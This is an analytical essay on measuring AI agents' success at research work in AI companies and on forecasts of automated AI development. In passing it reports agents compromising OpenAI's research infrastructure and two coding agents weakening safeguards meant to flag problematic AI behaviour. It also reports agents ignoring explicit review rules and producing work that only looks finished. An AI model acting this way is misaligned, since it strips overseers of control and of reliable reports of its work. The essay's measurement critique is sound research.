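Private instructions to the agent may not protect the developer either. When a company leads outsiders to believe that an employee can make deals, it may have to honour a deal that the employee had no permission to make. Courts might similarly treat an agent with a company email address and the title "procurement". The developer can reduce this risk by telling suppliers in writing, before talks begin, that no order is valid without a purchase order signed by a named employee. It then has to follow its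 own rule, because a supplier that has received payment for five unsigned orders has good reason to believe the sixth is valid.

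## How often agents succeed at this work inside AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published some of what they had seen when their own engineers gave agents real work. Their measurements cover AI research as a whole. One of OpenAI's figures is specifically about building environments, while the others relate less directly to data, recruitment and suppliers.

### OpenAI's success rates

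OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Rates for particular kinds of work vary far more than these figures do.

| Kind of work | Completed without human intervention |
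|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

OpenAI's summary gives the rates for monitoring, launching and inference code. The other two come from the Russian press account *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Its main figures match OpenAI's, so the 29% is probably right. But the account is not fully reliable, because it wrongly attributes the July hack of Hugging Face to that company's own agents instead of OpenAI's.

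TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. If these are comparable with the rates in the table, agents succeed less often at building environments than at building research infrastructure in general.

OpenAI's headline results don't include a success rate for collecting or cleaning data, so any estimate is a guess based on similar tasks. Reading failed expense claims to see what the model lacks resembles analysis, and writing a program to convert receipts to a common format is ordinary coding. Deciding which receipts to throw out has no close equivalent among the tasks in those results.

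According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rates for monitoring and inference code cover 1 August to 18 October. If the 29% covers the same eleven weeks, it is an average over a period when agents were improving, so the rate at the end may have been somewhat higher.

### How OpenAI counts a success

For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that analyzes records of what researchers asked their coding agents to do. The company sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and counted successes and failures where it could determine the outcome. Its charts leave out uncertain outcomes and any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November report uses an updated method, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those from September.

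Suppose an engineer asks an agent to add foreign currencies to the practice copy of the expense software and write ten tasks that use them. The classifier might estimate that this would take a person three hours. When the agent finishes, the engineer notices that the Swiss receipts show euros, and the agent corrects them in a minute. The engineer has what she wanted, but the task doesn't count as an autonomous success because she had to point out the mistake.

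Besides the 29%, some of the other environments probably needed only a correction or two to be useful. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If 60 out of 100 long tasks succeeded, for example, and 32 of those needed help, the autonomous success rate would be 28%, even though researchers got usable work from 60% of the tasks.

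The autonomous rate matters for an overnight job, because nobody is awake to tell the agent about the Swiss receipts. An engineer who works alongside the agent all day would care more about the 60% rate.

### Why environments are harder than monitoring

Epoch AI's task list describes monitoring as watching training and evaluation runs, catching problems as they emerge and getting the run working properly again. A monitoring agent reads numbers that the training program already produces, and engineers have seen many of the possible faults before. If the agent restarts a crashed machine, the result is clear within minutes.

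An agent that builds an expense environment gets less automatic feedback on its mistakes. It can check whether the login page loads, but no error message appears when the policy folder contradicts the grader. The agent also has to work out what the engineer left unsaid, such as whether managers can approve their own claims. This explanation is an inference from the nature of the two jobs, and it doesn't account for every result. Agents launch training runs successfully on their own only 35% of the time, even though the task sounds routine. Perhaps researchers step in early because a wrong setting on a large run wastes so much money.

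OpenAI's security measures may also have lowered the success rate for environments. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training. It then restored the service with significant additional restrictions, and teams had to reconfigure their workflows. The task-level rates cover a period that began twelve days after the shutdown, so unfamiliar restrictions could have caused some of the failures. OpenAI's published figures don't separate this effect from the difficulty of the work.

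Some evidence from outside the classifier supports the high success rate for technical questions. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments noted falling attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined. People wouldn't stop asking their colleagues for help if the agents' answers were mostly wrong. A comparable sign for training environments would be that engineers no longer rebuild what the agents give them.

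### What a 29% success rate is worth

An engineer who delegates an environment has to check the result, and build the environment by hand if the agent failed. On average,

engineer's time = checking time + (1 − success rate) × time to build by hand

Delegating to an agent saves time if checking its work takes less than the time to build by hand multiplied by the agent's success rate. If an environment takes four hours to build by hand, checking must take less than about 70 minutes (0.29 × 4 hours) at a 29% success rate. At 79%, the limit is just over three hours.

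The formula slightly understates the agent's usefulness because it assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing worth keeping. It also assumes that the engineer catches every fault, which overstates the agent's usefulness. Seventy minutes is enough to check whether an upload button works, but probably not to check an application with dozens of tools and a set of graders.

An engineer could run three agents on the same specification and keep the best result. If their failures were unrelated, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. But the engineer might have to inspect all three environments to find the good one, and if the specification omits the rule about client dinners, all three agents are likely to get that rule wrong. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had run at least four agents at once, and more than 10% had run at least 16, though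 not necessarily on the same job.

A developer that wants to check less has to delegate smaller tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of AI forecasts by the technology writer Naam, estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Naam puts the figure for Google at about nine minutes. He adjusted OpenAI's number upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. A person could write the grader for Dana's trip to Lyon in a quarter of an hour, but not ten tasks and the software to run them in.

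OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value their agents highly. In one internal poll, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers may be exaggerated. They are still compatible with modest success rates, because an agent can save time even when its work needs correcting.

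The median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up from $1,500 in September. This increase isn't a good measure of how much more work the agents did. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes it partly to possible shifts towards more expensive models and to changes in how the agents behave.

Staff told OpenAI that AI was still worse than they were at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone used it at scale. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct. People may overrate their own judgement, but the complaint about data quality matters here because an agent must be able to recognise bad data before it can be left to clean a dataset.

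### Staff choose what to delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure ability alone. The possible effect is large. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring jobs and 20% of environment jobs. If monitoring makes up 10 of every 100 tasks that staff delegate in March, the overall rate is

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 20% = 26%

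If monitoring makes up 45 of every 100 tasks in October, the rate is 47%, even though the agents haven't improved at anything.

Something similar may have happened to a lesser degree. Between January and August, the use of agents at OpenAI grew notably for monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. Sorting tasks by length doesn't remove the problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour environment job fall into the same group.

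But staff also began giving agents higher-level and longer tasks. If an engineer who used to ask for a single receipt generator now asks for a whole expense application, the success rate can fall even if the agent has improved. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger. The increase was large at both task lengths, and researchers chose to use agents much more, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

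A similar problem affects the 29% figure. Engineers may keep the most delicate environments for themselves, in which case agents would do worse on the full range of the work. They may instead keep the easy ones, because explaining those takes longer than building them, and then agents would do better on the full range.

### Uncertain outcomes and mistaken successes

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can shift a success rate in either direction. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and 46% of the other 70 succeeded, that is about 32 successes. The true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. Work on training environments may have many uncertain outcomes, because an engineer can set an environment aside and learn whether it was any good only weeks later, when a model trains in it.

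The classifier can also take a failure for a success. Suppose it recognises 95% of real successes but wrongly accepts 10% of failures. Then

measured rate = 0.95 × true rate + 0.10 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 20% would appear as 27%, and a true rate of 80% as 78%. These mistakes inflate low rates most, and the rate for environments is one of the lowest. They are also easy to make in this work, because an agent that reports a working expense application with every test passing looks successful in the record even if the tests contain the wrong rule about wine.

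If the classifier's error rates stayed the same, they would have made the rise between March and October look slightly smaller, so they can't have caused it. The greater danger is that newer agents get better at producing work that only looks finished. This happened with the Remote Labor Index, where the AI judge accepted far too many of the newer models' projects. A company can test for this by having engineers recheck a random sample from each month.

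Success rates also may not show damage that an agent does while completing its task. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude does, which is different from how often Claude succeeds. The company had its own models rate internal records of the work using Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" corresponds to level 4, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

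Some of the jump may come from the scale having discrete levels. An agent that writes twenty expense tasks but asks the engineer to settle three questions might count as level 3. A slightly better version that settles those questions itself and submits the tasks for approval would reach level 4. If many jobs were just short of level 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have moved a large share of the company's work to that level within a few months.

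Infobae reports only the overall share of work that Claude leads, with no separate figure for data and environments, so readers can infer almost nothing about those tasks. If they made up a fifth of Anthropic's research work, the overall share would be 26% whether Claude led none of them and about a third of everything else, or all of them and only 7.5% of everything else.

Judging who led a piece of work is probably easier than judging whether the work is good, so Claude's ratings of Claude may be more reliable than an AI judge's opinion of a bathroom design. But the records may omit much of what people contributed. For instance, an engineer might learn over lunch with an accountant how German auditors treat missing invoices, then type a single precise request that an agent works on for two hours without interruption. The record would show the agent leading the work from a short instruction,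 but would not include the conversation that made the instruction possible.

Outsiders can't check these ratings as easily as they can question OpenAI's success rates. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed or as good. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic from the inside, but it estimated the company's overall pace of progress. Naam writes that Anthropic forced METR to redact the most compelling evidence.

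Both companies also have an interest in the results. OpenAI had set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and reported that month that its own measurements showed it had succeeded. The goal gave it a reason to choose generous measures. But it also published success rates of 25% and 35% for work central to its business, which a company that only wanted to impress investors could have left out.

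### Recruitment and supplier work leave few records

Neither company has published a success rate for recruiting experts or buying from suppliers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, comes closest to covering the supplier work. It examines how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. For the median researcher, the increase was more than fiftyfold.

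Tokens measure how much text a model produced, so a lawyer who gets a good contract summary on the first request uses fewer than one who has to ask four times. The increase shows that the legal staff found uses for the tools, but those could be drafting contracts with data suppliers, summarising court decisions or writing emails. Johnston and colleagues also found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year, but this share counts requests whether or not Codex completed them.

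Even a perfect classifier would miss much of the work in a purchase, because some of it leaves few records. Suppose a developer orders 200 expense tasks. An agent drafts the specification, compares three quotes and prepares the contract, which leaves hundreds of pages of records. A manager spends two afternoons on the phone persuading the supplier to add a clause promising to replace faulty tasks for free, which leaves one calendar entry. Anyone who rates the purchase from the agent's records would conclude that the agent led it, although the manager negotiated the clause that will save the most money.

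OpenAI's research figures probably exclude most of this work. They cover members of the research organisation, some of whom manage projects or build infrastructure, but not recruiters or buyers in other departments. To measure these jobs, a company would have to start from a list of completed hires and orders and ask the people involved who did each step.

### An outside test of agents' judgement about data

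The companies' reports describe tasks of a few hours that a researcher has already defined. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more demanding test by a team based at Princeton. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave those questions to agents. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model fees. The researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

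Poor judgement about data was one of the reasons. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. In the expense project, an agent might correctly suspect that the model misreads faded receipts, but test the idea on twenty receipts it made up itself. Because these would all be legible, the model would read them without trouble and the agent would abandon its diagnosis, though a record of the session could still look like competent work.

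The agents also noticed problems without solving them. Their own AI-generated reviews contained many of the criticisms that the experts made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to seek a review, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent. An agent might therefore give a developer a long list of a dataset's faults without fixing them.

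Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Most data jobs are better defined than a research paper, so agents should do better at them. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures, since an agent can complete nearly half of the three-hour tasks and still do badly on a six-day project in which it has to decide what the tasks are.

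### Better measures

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI companies have automated their research and how well people oversee it. The paper notes that there is little data on how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. For data and environment work, this rate is perhaps the most important number missing from the companies' reports.

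The table applies some of Chan and colleagues' metrics to the expense project. The middle column gives illustrative examples, and the last column gives their view of the effort involved.

| Metric | What a developer could record | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people and AI | Results of environment jobs assigned at random to engineers with or without agents | Significant |
| How researchers spend their time | Hours spent writing tasks, correcting them and talking to suppliers | Moderate |
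| Retrospective checks of oversight | Faults that reviewers missed in tasks they had approved | The most |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | Which agents can email suppliers, approve tasks or spend money | Low |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Share of large orders that an agent chose or approved | Low |
| Headcount and capital's share of spending | Number of research staff, and spending on computing compared with wages | Low |

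A randomised trial would deal with the problem that staff choose what to delegate. A developer could list 60 environments it needs and randomly assign half to engineers who may use agents and half to engineers who may not, so that both groups get a similar mix of easy and difficult jobs. Accountants could then inspect the results without knowing which group built each environment. The trial would slow the company down somewhat, because half of the engineers would have to work without their usual tools, which OpenAI's survey suggests they would hate.

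Rechecking old work would show how many apparent successes were real. Suppose experts recheck 100 environments that a company's classifier counted as successes six months ago, and find serious faults in 20. Then a measured autonomous success rate of 29% should have been about 23%. Repeating the check twice a year would also show whether the company's reviewers were keeping up as agents produced more.

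Headcount is easy to measure, but a drop doesn't necessarily mean that agents have automated the work. If a developer closes its environment team and buys the same tasks from a start-up, it employs fewer people, but the start-up's accountants still do the work by hand. To detect automation, the developer would have to count its suppliers' labour as well as its own. Suppliers have little reason to disclose how much of a $1,000 task a model wrote.

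Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together because none of them tracks automation perfectly. For example, they would be concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-produced work. Because a company might refuse to publish figures that reveal its spending or its next product, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for such figures, possibly with only industry-wide totals. They also suggest that companies share some of the other figures with outside auditors.

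## What this implies for forecasts of automated AI development

An agent may write the code for an experiment in a tenth of the time an engineer would need, while the engineer still waits three weeks for a supplier to deliver the tasks. Anyone forecasting automated AI development has to make assumptions about how often such delays occur and how much they slow the whole company.

### How a slow part limits the whole

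Suppose the developer needs 20 weeks to produce a better expense model. Coding, experiments and training runs take 16 weeks. The other four are spent agreeing an order with a supplier, waiting for the delivery and having accountants check it. If agents make the coding, experiments and training runs ten times faster but don't speed up the data and supplier work, the 16 weeks shrink to 1.6. The whole project then takes 5.6 weeks, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before, and the share of time spent on data and supplier work rises from 20% to 71%.

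Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share₁ ÷ speed-up₁ + share₂ ÷ speed-up₂)

If data and supplier work takes 20% of development time and agents make only the other 80% 10 times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.20 ÷ 1 + 0.80 ÷ 10), or about 3.6 times. If agents also make the data and supplier work 1.5 times faster, the overall speedup rises to 1 ÷ (0.20 ÷ 1.5 + 0.80 ÷ 10), or about 4.7 times.

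The 20% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. The second and third columns of the table assume that all other work becomes ten times faster. The last column assumes that other work takes no time and that data and supplier work gets no faster.

| Share of time on data and suppliers | No gain on that part | That part 1.5 times faster | Other work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 7.8 | 20 |
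| 20% | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

If dealing with suppliers took 40% of a developer's time before automation, and all its other work is now ten times faster, a modest improvement in dealing with suppliers would save more time than eliminating all the remaining coding and experiments.

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. It uses similar reasoning to explain the gap. Engineering is only part of the labour, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more spending on data. Amdahl's law gives about the same answer, 1.18, if engineering makes up 40% of the total.

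### What the formula leaves out

A developer can place its order in the first week and run experiments while the supplier works, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that one job follows another. If the developer already did this, the old project took 16 weeks, and the supplier's four weeks did not lengthen it. After the speed-up, the experiments take 1.6 weeks, but the project takes four because it has to wait for the delivery. The developer could order even earlier, but only if it knows what the next model will get wrong.

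A better base model can also make a step unnecessary. If the next model already reads creased foreign receipts, nobody has to order more of them. Without the four weeks of supplier work, the project takes 1.6 weeks, a 12.5-fold speed-up.

Faster experiments can also create extra work. A team that tries ten ideas a month instead of one may need twice as much from its suppliers, in which case the project takes 9.6 weeks and the speed-up falls to 2.1. Toner and colleagues describe a version of this as the "expanding pie" model, in which researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In a related objection, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues against measuring the fraction of work done by AI, because having AI changes which work a company does.

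Finally, a developer can substitute one kind of work for another, for instance by generating tasks instead of buying them. Economists describe how easily this works with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If staff move their time to wherever it is most useful,

total speed-up = (share₁ × speed-up₁^(σ−1) + share₂ × speed-up₂^(σ−1))^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

When σ is 0, the two kinds of work can't replace each other and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With the same shares as before and no gain on data work, the total is 3.6 at σ = 0, about 4.9 at σ = 0.5, and 8.2 at σ = 2. It approaches 6.3 as σ approaches 1.

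Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a model of this kind to interpret an eightfold increase in Anthropic's output of code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code and other work had to go together in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only have doubled the output of code. So either researchers can partly replace other work with code, or they produce a lot of code that adds little. In the version METR published (2026), a σ below about 0.5 means that coding must have become at least 23 times faster. Yet the overall gain in researchers' output hardly depends on σ. The formula gives a factor of about 2.7 at σ = 0.5 and 2.9 at σ = 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

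For data work, σ probably varies widely from item to item. A developer can easily replace bought taxi receipts with generated ones, but more code can't replace an auditor's knowledge of an unwritten rule, however cheap code becomes.

### Why the constraint may loosen

Agents that build environments can help to train better agents, which may then build better environments. Suppose each new model makes data and supplier work 1.5 times faster than the last model did, while other development work stays at ten times its original speed. The total speed-up rises from 3.6 times to 4.7, then 5.9, then 7.2. It can't exceed 12.5 times unless the other work speeds up further, though better agents would presumably help with that too.

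A reader raised this loop in the comments on Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 Redwood Research blog post about scaling up reinforcement learning. The reader thought Greenblatt's thesis conflicted with the idea that automated environment building could bring large gains, and asked why he didn't give that possibility more weight. The reader also asked whether models were really many years away from building demanding environments on their own, such as most of the software that lets a model play Pokémon.

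The idea that AI could write most of the code for training environments looks more plausible now than it may have in 2025, given that a model rewrote a Game Boy emulator and a Pokémon battle simulator for Karten and colleagues. Writing most of the code is no longer the hard part, though people still designed the tests.

How much the loop could save depends partly on the cost of training. Greenblatt estimated that the computing for reinforcement learning on one hard software task would cost around $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Another reader thought this was 10 or 100 times too low, because a developer might run about 100 training steps with around 100 attempts in each. At the same price per attempt, those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000. Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 falls within that range.

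Suppose a task costs $1,000 to buy. If training on it costs $100, an agent that makes the task for free cuts the total by 91%. If training costs $2,400, the agent cuts the total by only 29%. The more computing each task uses, the less a developer gains from making tasks cheaper and the more it gains from making them better. A developer with plenty of money, though, may care more about getting the tasks a few weeks sooner than about saving on them.

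Some evidence also suggests that this kind of training can change the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted data held back from the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Developers train these models largely with reinforcement learning, so the tasks and graders used in that training probably contributed a good deal, though the result doesn't show that agents built them.

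### Why it may persist

The workshop report by Toner and colleagues describes the loop as the "productivity-multiplier" model. In its explosive version, AI first raises productivity by perhaps 20%, then multiplies it by ten, a hundred and a thousand, overcoming each bottleneck as it appears. In the version that fizzles, AI does more and more of the research, but each round of effort yields too little improvement to drive the next. Another model applies Amdahl's law to the whole company, where some activities are hard to automate and hold back the rest.

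Gains from automating environment building could stall if the graders that agents write stay unreliable. A better agent can produce ten times as many tasks, but the developer can safely use only as many as people have time to check.

Toner and colleagues also expect agents to have trouble with tasks they call "messy", which have imprecise instructions, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or have results that are hard to measure. Buying training data has all of these features. Benchmarks contain few messy tasks because clean ones are easier to score, so rising scores are weak evidence that agents are getting better at dealing with suppliers.

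Outside firms work at their own speed. An agent can draft a contract in two minutes, but the supplier's lawyer may take a week to read it, and an accounting firm may need its clients' permission before it shares any records. These firms can use agents too, which would shorten some of the delays. But even if two agents agreed on a contract's wording within hours, it could still take days to get a director's signature.

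Some knowledge also takes time to produce. Workshop participants disagreed about how much AI would need *serial experimentation*, which means trying something, seeing the result and using it to choose the next attempt. Simulation can shorten this process, as in the vending-machine test. One of Greenblatt's readers asked whether training for a month-long job would require an environment that lasts a month, and whether AI could simulate all the people involved. With a simulated clock, the environment doesn't have to run for a month, and a simulated German auditor can reply instantly, but the developer still has to find out how real German auditors behave.

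The argument that data will remain a constraint is weakest for AI research itself. Toner and colleagues point out that AI companies are unusually well placed to collect data on their own research, since their engineers produce code, experiment records and corrections as they work. The companies may lack "last-mile" data for other fields, the real-world examples specific to each job. A company could therefore automate most of its own research and still need an accounting firm's help to train a model to handle German hotel invoices.

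The size of the gap would depend on sample efficiency, or how little data a model needs to learn a new skill. If later models can learn expense filing from 20 finished claims and a conversation with one accountant, the supplier's four weeks may shrink to a day. If they still need hundreds of experts per skill, faster research would mostly give companies more things to buy. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether sample efficiency improves as companies automate their research. Forecasters would learn more about data work from this than from another coding benchmark.

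Evidence so far is unlikely to persuade either side, because people who expect slow progress can treat each weakness as a lasting limit, while people who expect fast progress can blame the agents' tools. The participants' example from July 2025 was models' difficulty using a mouse and keyboard. People could have the same argument today about an agent that fails to get a supplier to answer its emails.

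### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

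METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. The team held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, staff surveys, and records of code and of spending on agents.

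The main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how steeply it rose in two periods:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

The index now rises 1.9 times as fast as it used to (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so it gained about as much in the past year as it used to gain in two.

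Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of data and method give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for this gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was set too low.

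The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models rule out a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived with no lasting change in pace, an explanation he argues the public models alone could support.

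METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI mainly assisted researchers and made few contributions entirely on its own. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because staff answered without much thought and because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small and loosely worded staff survey.

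METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether from data, algorithms or computing power. It isn't confident, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed information came in. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

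According to METR's summary, the estimate may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR adds that it may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, further automation could increase the pace, and AECI has sometimes grown less than models' real-world impact.

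### What a doubling reveals about data work

If data and supplier work took a fifth of the time, as assumed earlier, and hasn't sped up at all, the rest must have become about 2.7 times faster to double the overall speed. The overall speed would also double if both parts became twice as fast. METR's estimate is consistent with both cases, but they lead to very different forecasts. In the first case, the company is approaching a limit of five times its original speed, while in the second there is no obvious limit.

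If tasks are done one after another and overall speed doubles, the tasks that didn't get faster can have taken at most half of the original time. Across METR's range of speed-ups, this limit runs from a third (at 3 times) to 77% (at 1.3 times), and a limit of 77% rules out very little. These limits are rough because benchmark points per month don't measure the same thing as weeks per project.

Higher spending could also hide a bottleneck. If Anthropic had doubled its purchases of training environments during the year, its models might have improved faster without agents speeding up the building of those environments. METR's finding about training compute wouldn't rule this out. The public list of the data METR saw includes measures of data efficiency, but nothing on suppliers, contracts or recruitment.

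The index also favours work for which training environments are easiest to build, because tasks with checkable answers suit both benchmarks and training. A company might double its pace on such tasks without getting any faster at teaching models to negotiate, manage people or judge whether an explanation is convincing. METR says it is less certain how far the acceleration carries over to broader, less well-specified tasks.

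People who had seen the internal figures found no data bottleneck in sight. This is more direct evidence, and it is some evidence against the view that suppliers are about to hold Anthropic back. However, "data" could mean text for early training, environments or both, and outsiders cannot check which because of the redactions.

### Dated forecasts

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was probably too cautious, since the top of its range is the lowest figure METR considers unsurprising. METR's public results don't include an estimate of how much of the speedup came from training environments, so they can't be used to judge whether the forecast was wrong about environments in particular.

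The table compares three more recent statements about the next year or two. The second is from the writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

| Statement | Basis | Treatment of data and supplier work |
|---|---|---|
| METR: no significant bottleneck seen in the next 12 months | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic | Considers data as a possible bottleneck, with the details redacted |
| Todd: Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year | Extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures | No separate estimate |
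| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A company goal | No separate estimate |

An extrapolation like Todd's depends heavily on the curve chosen. A straight line through Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026, about 1% and 26%, reaches 50% around February 2027 and 100% a year later. A curve that keeps steepening reaches those levels sooner, while one that flattens near 100% may never reach it.

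The flattening matters most for data and supplier work, because the jobs that remain are likely to be the hardest for agents. Suppose agents take over 95% of the work and do it in almost no time, but the last 5% consists of phone calls, signatures and visits to accounting firms. The work as a whole then becomes at most 20 times faster. That would still be an enormous change, even without full automation. METR (2026) similarly criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

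Mowshowitz goes further than Todd and writes that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, may be less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Outsiders may find it increasingly difficult to tell whether either is the case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, even in public models.

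Any of the dated forecasts could still come true if expense data stayed scarce, because they concern AI research, for which companies can collect much of the data themselves. Scarce data is a bigger problem for forecasts that AI will do accounting, law or management equally well soon after one of these dates. Such a forecast needs its own estimate of how many examples each new skill requires, who holds them and how long it takes to get them.
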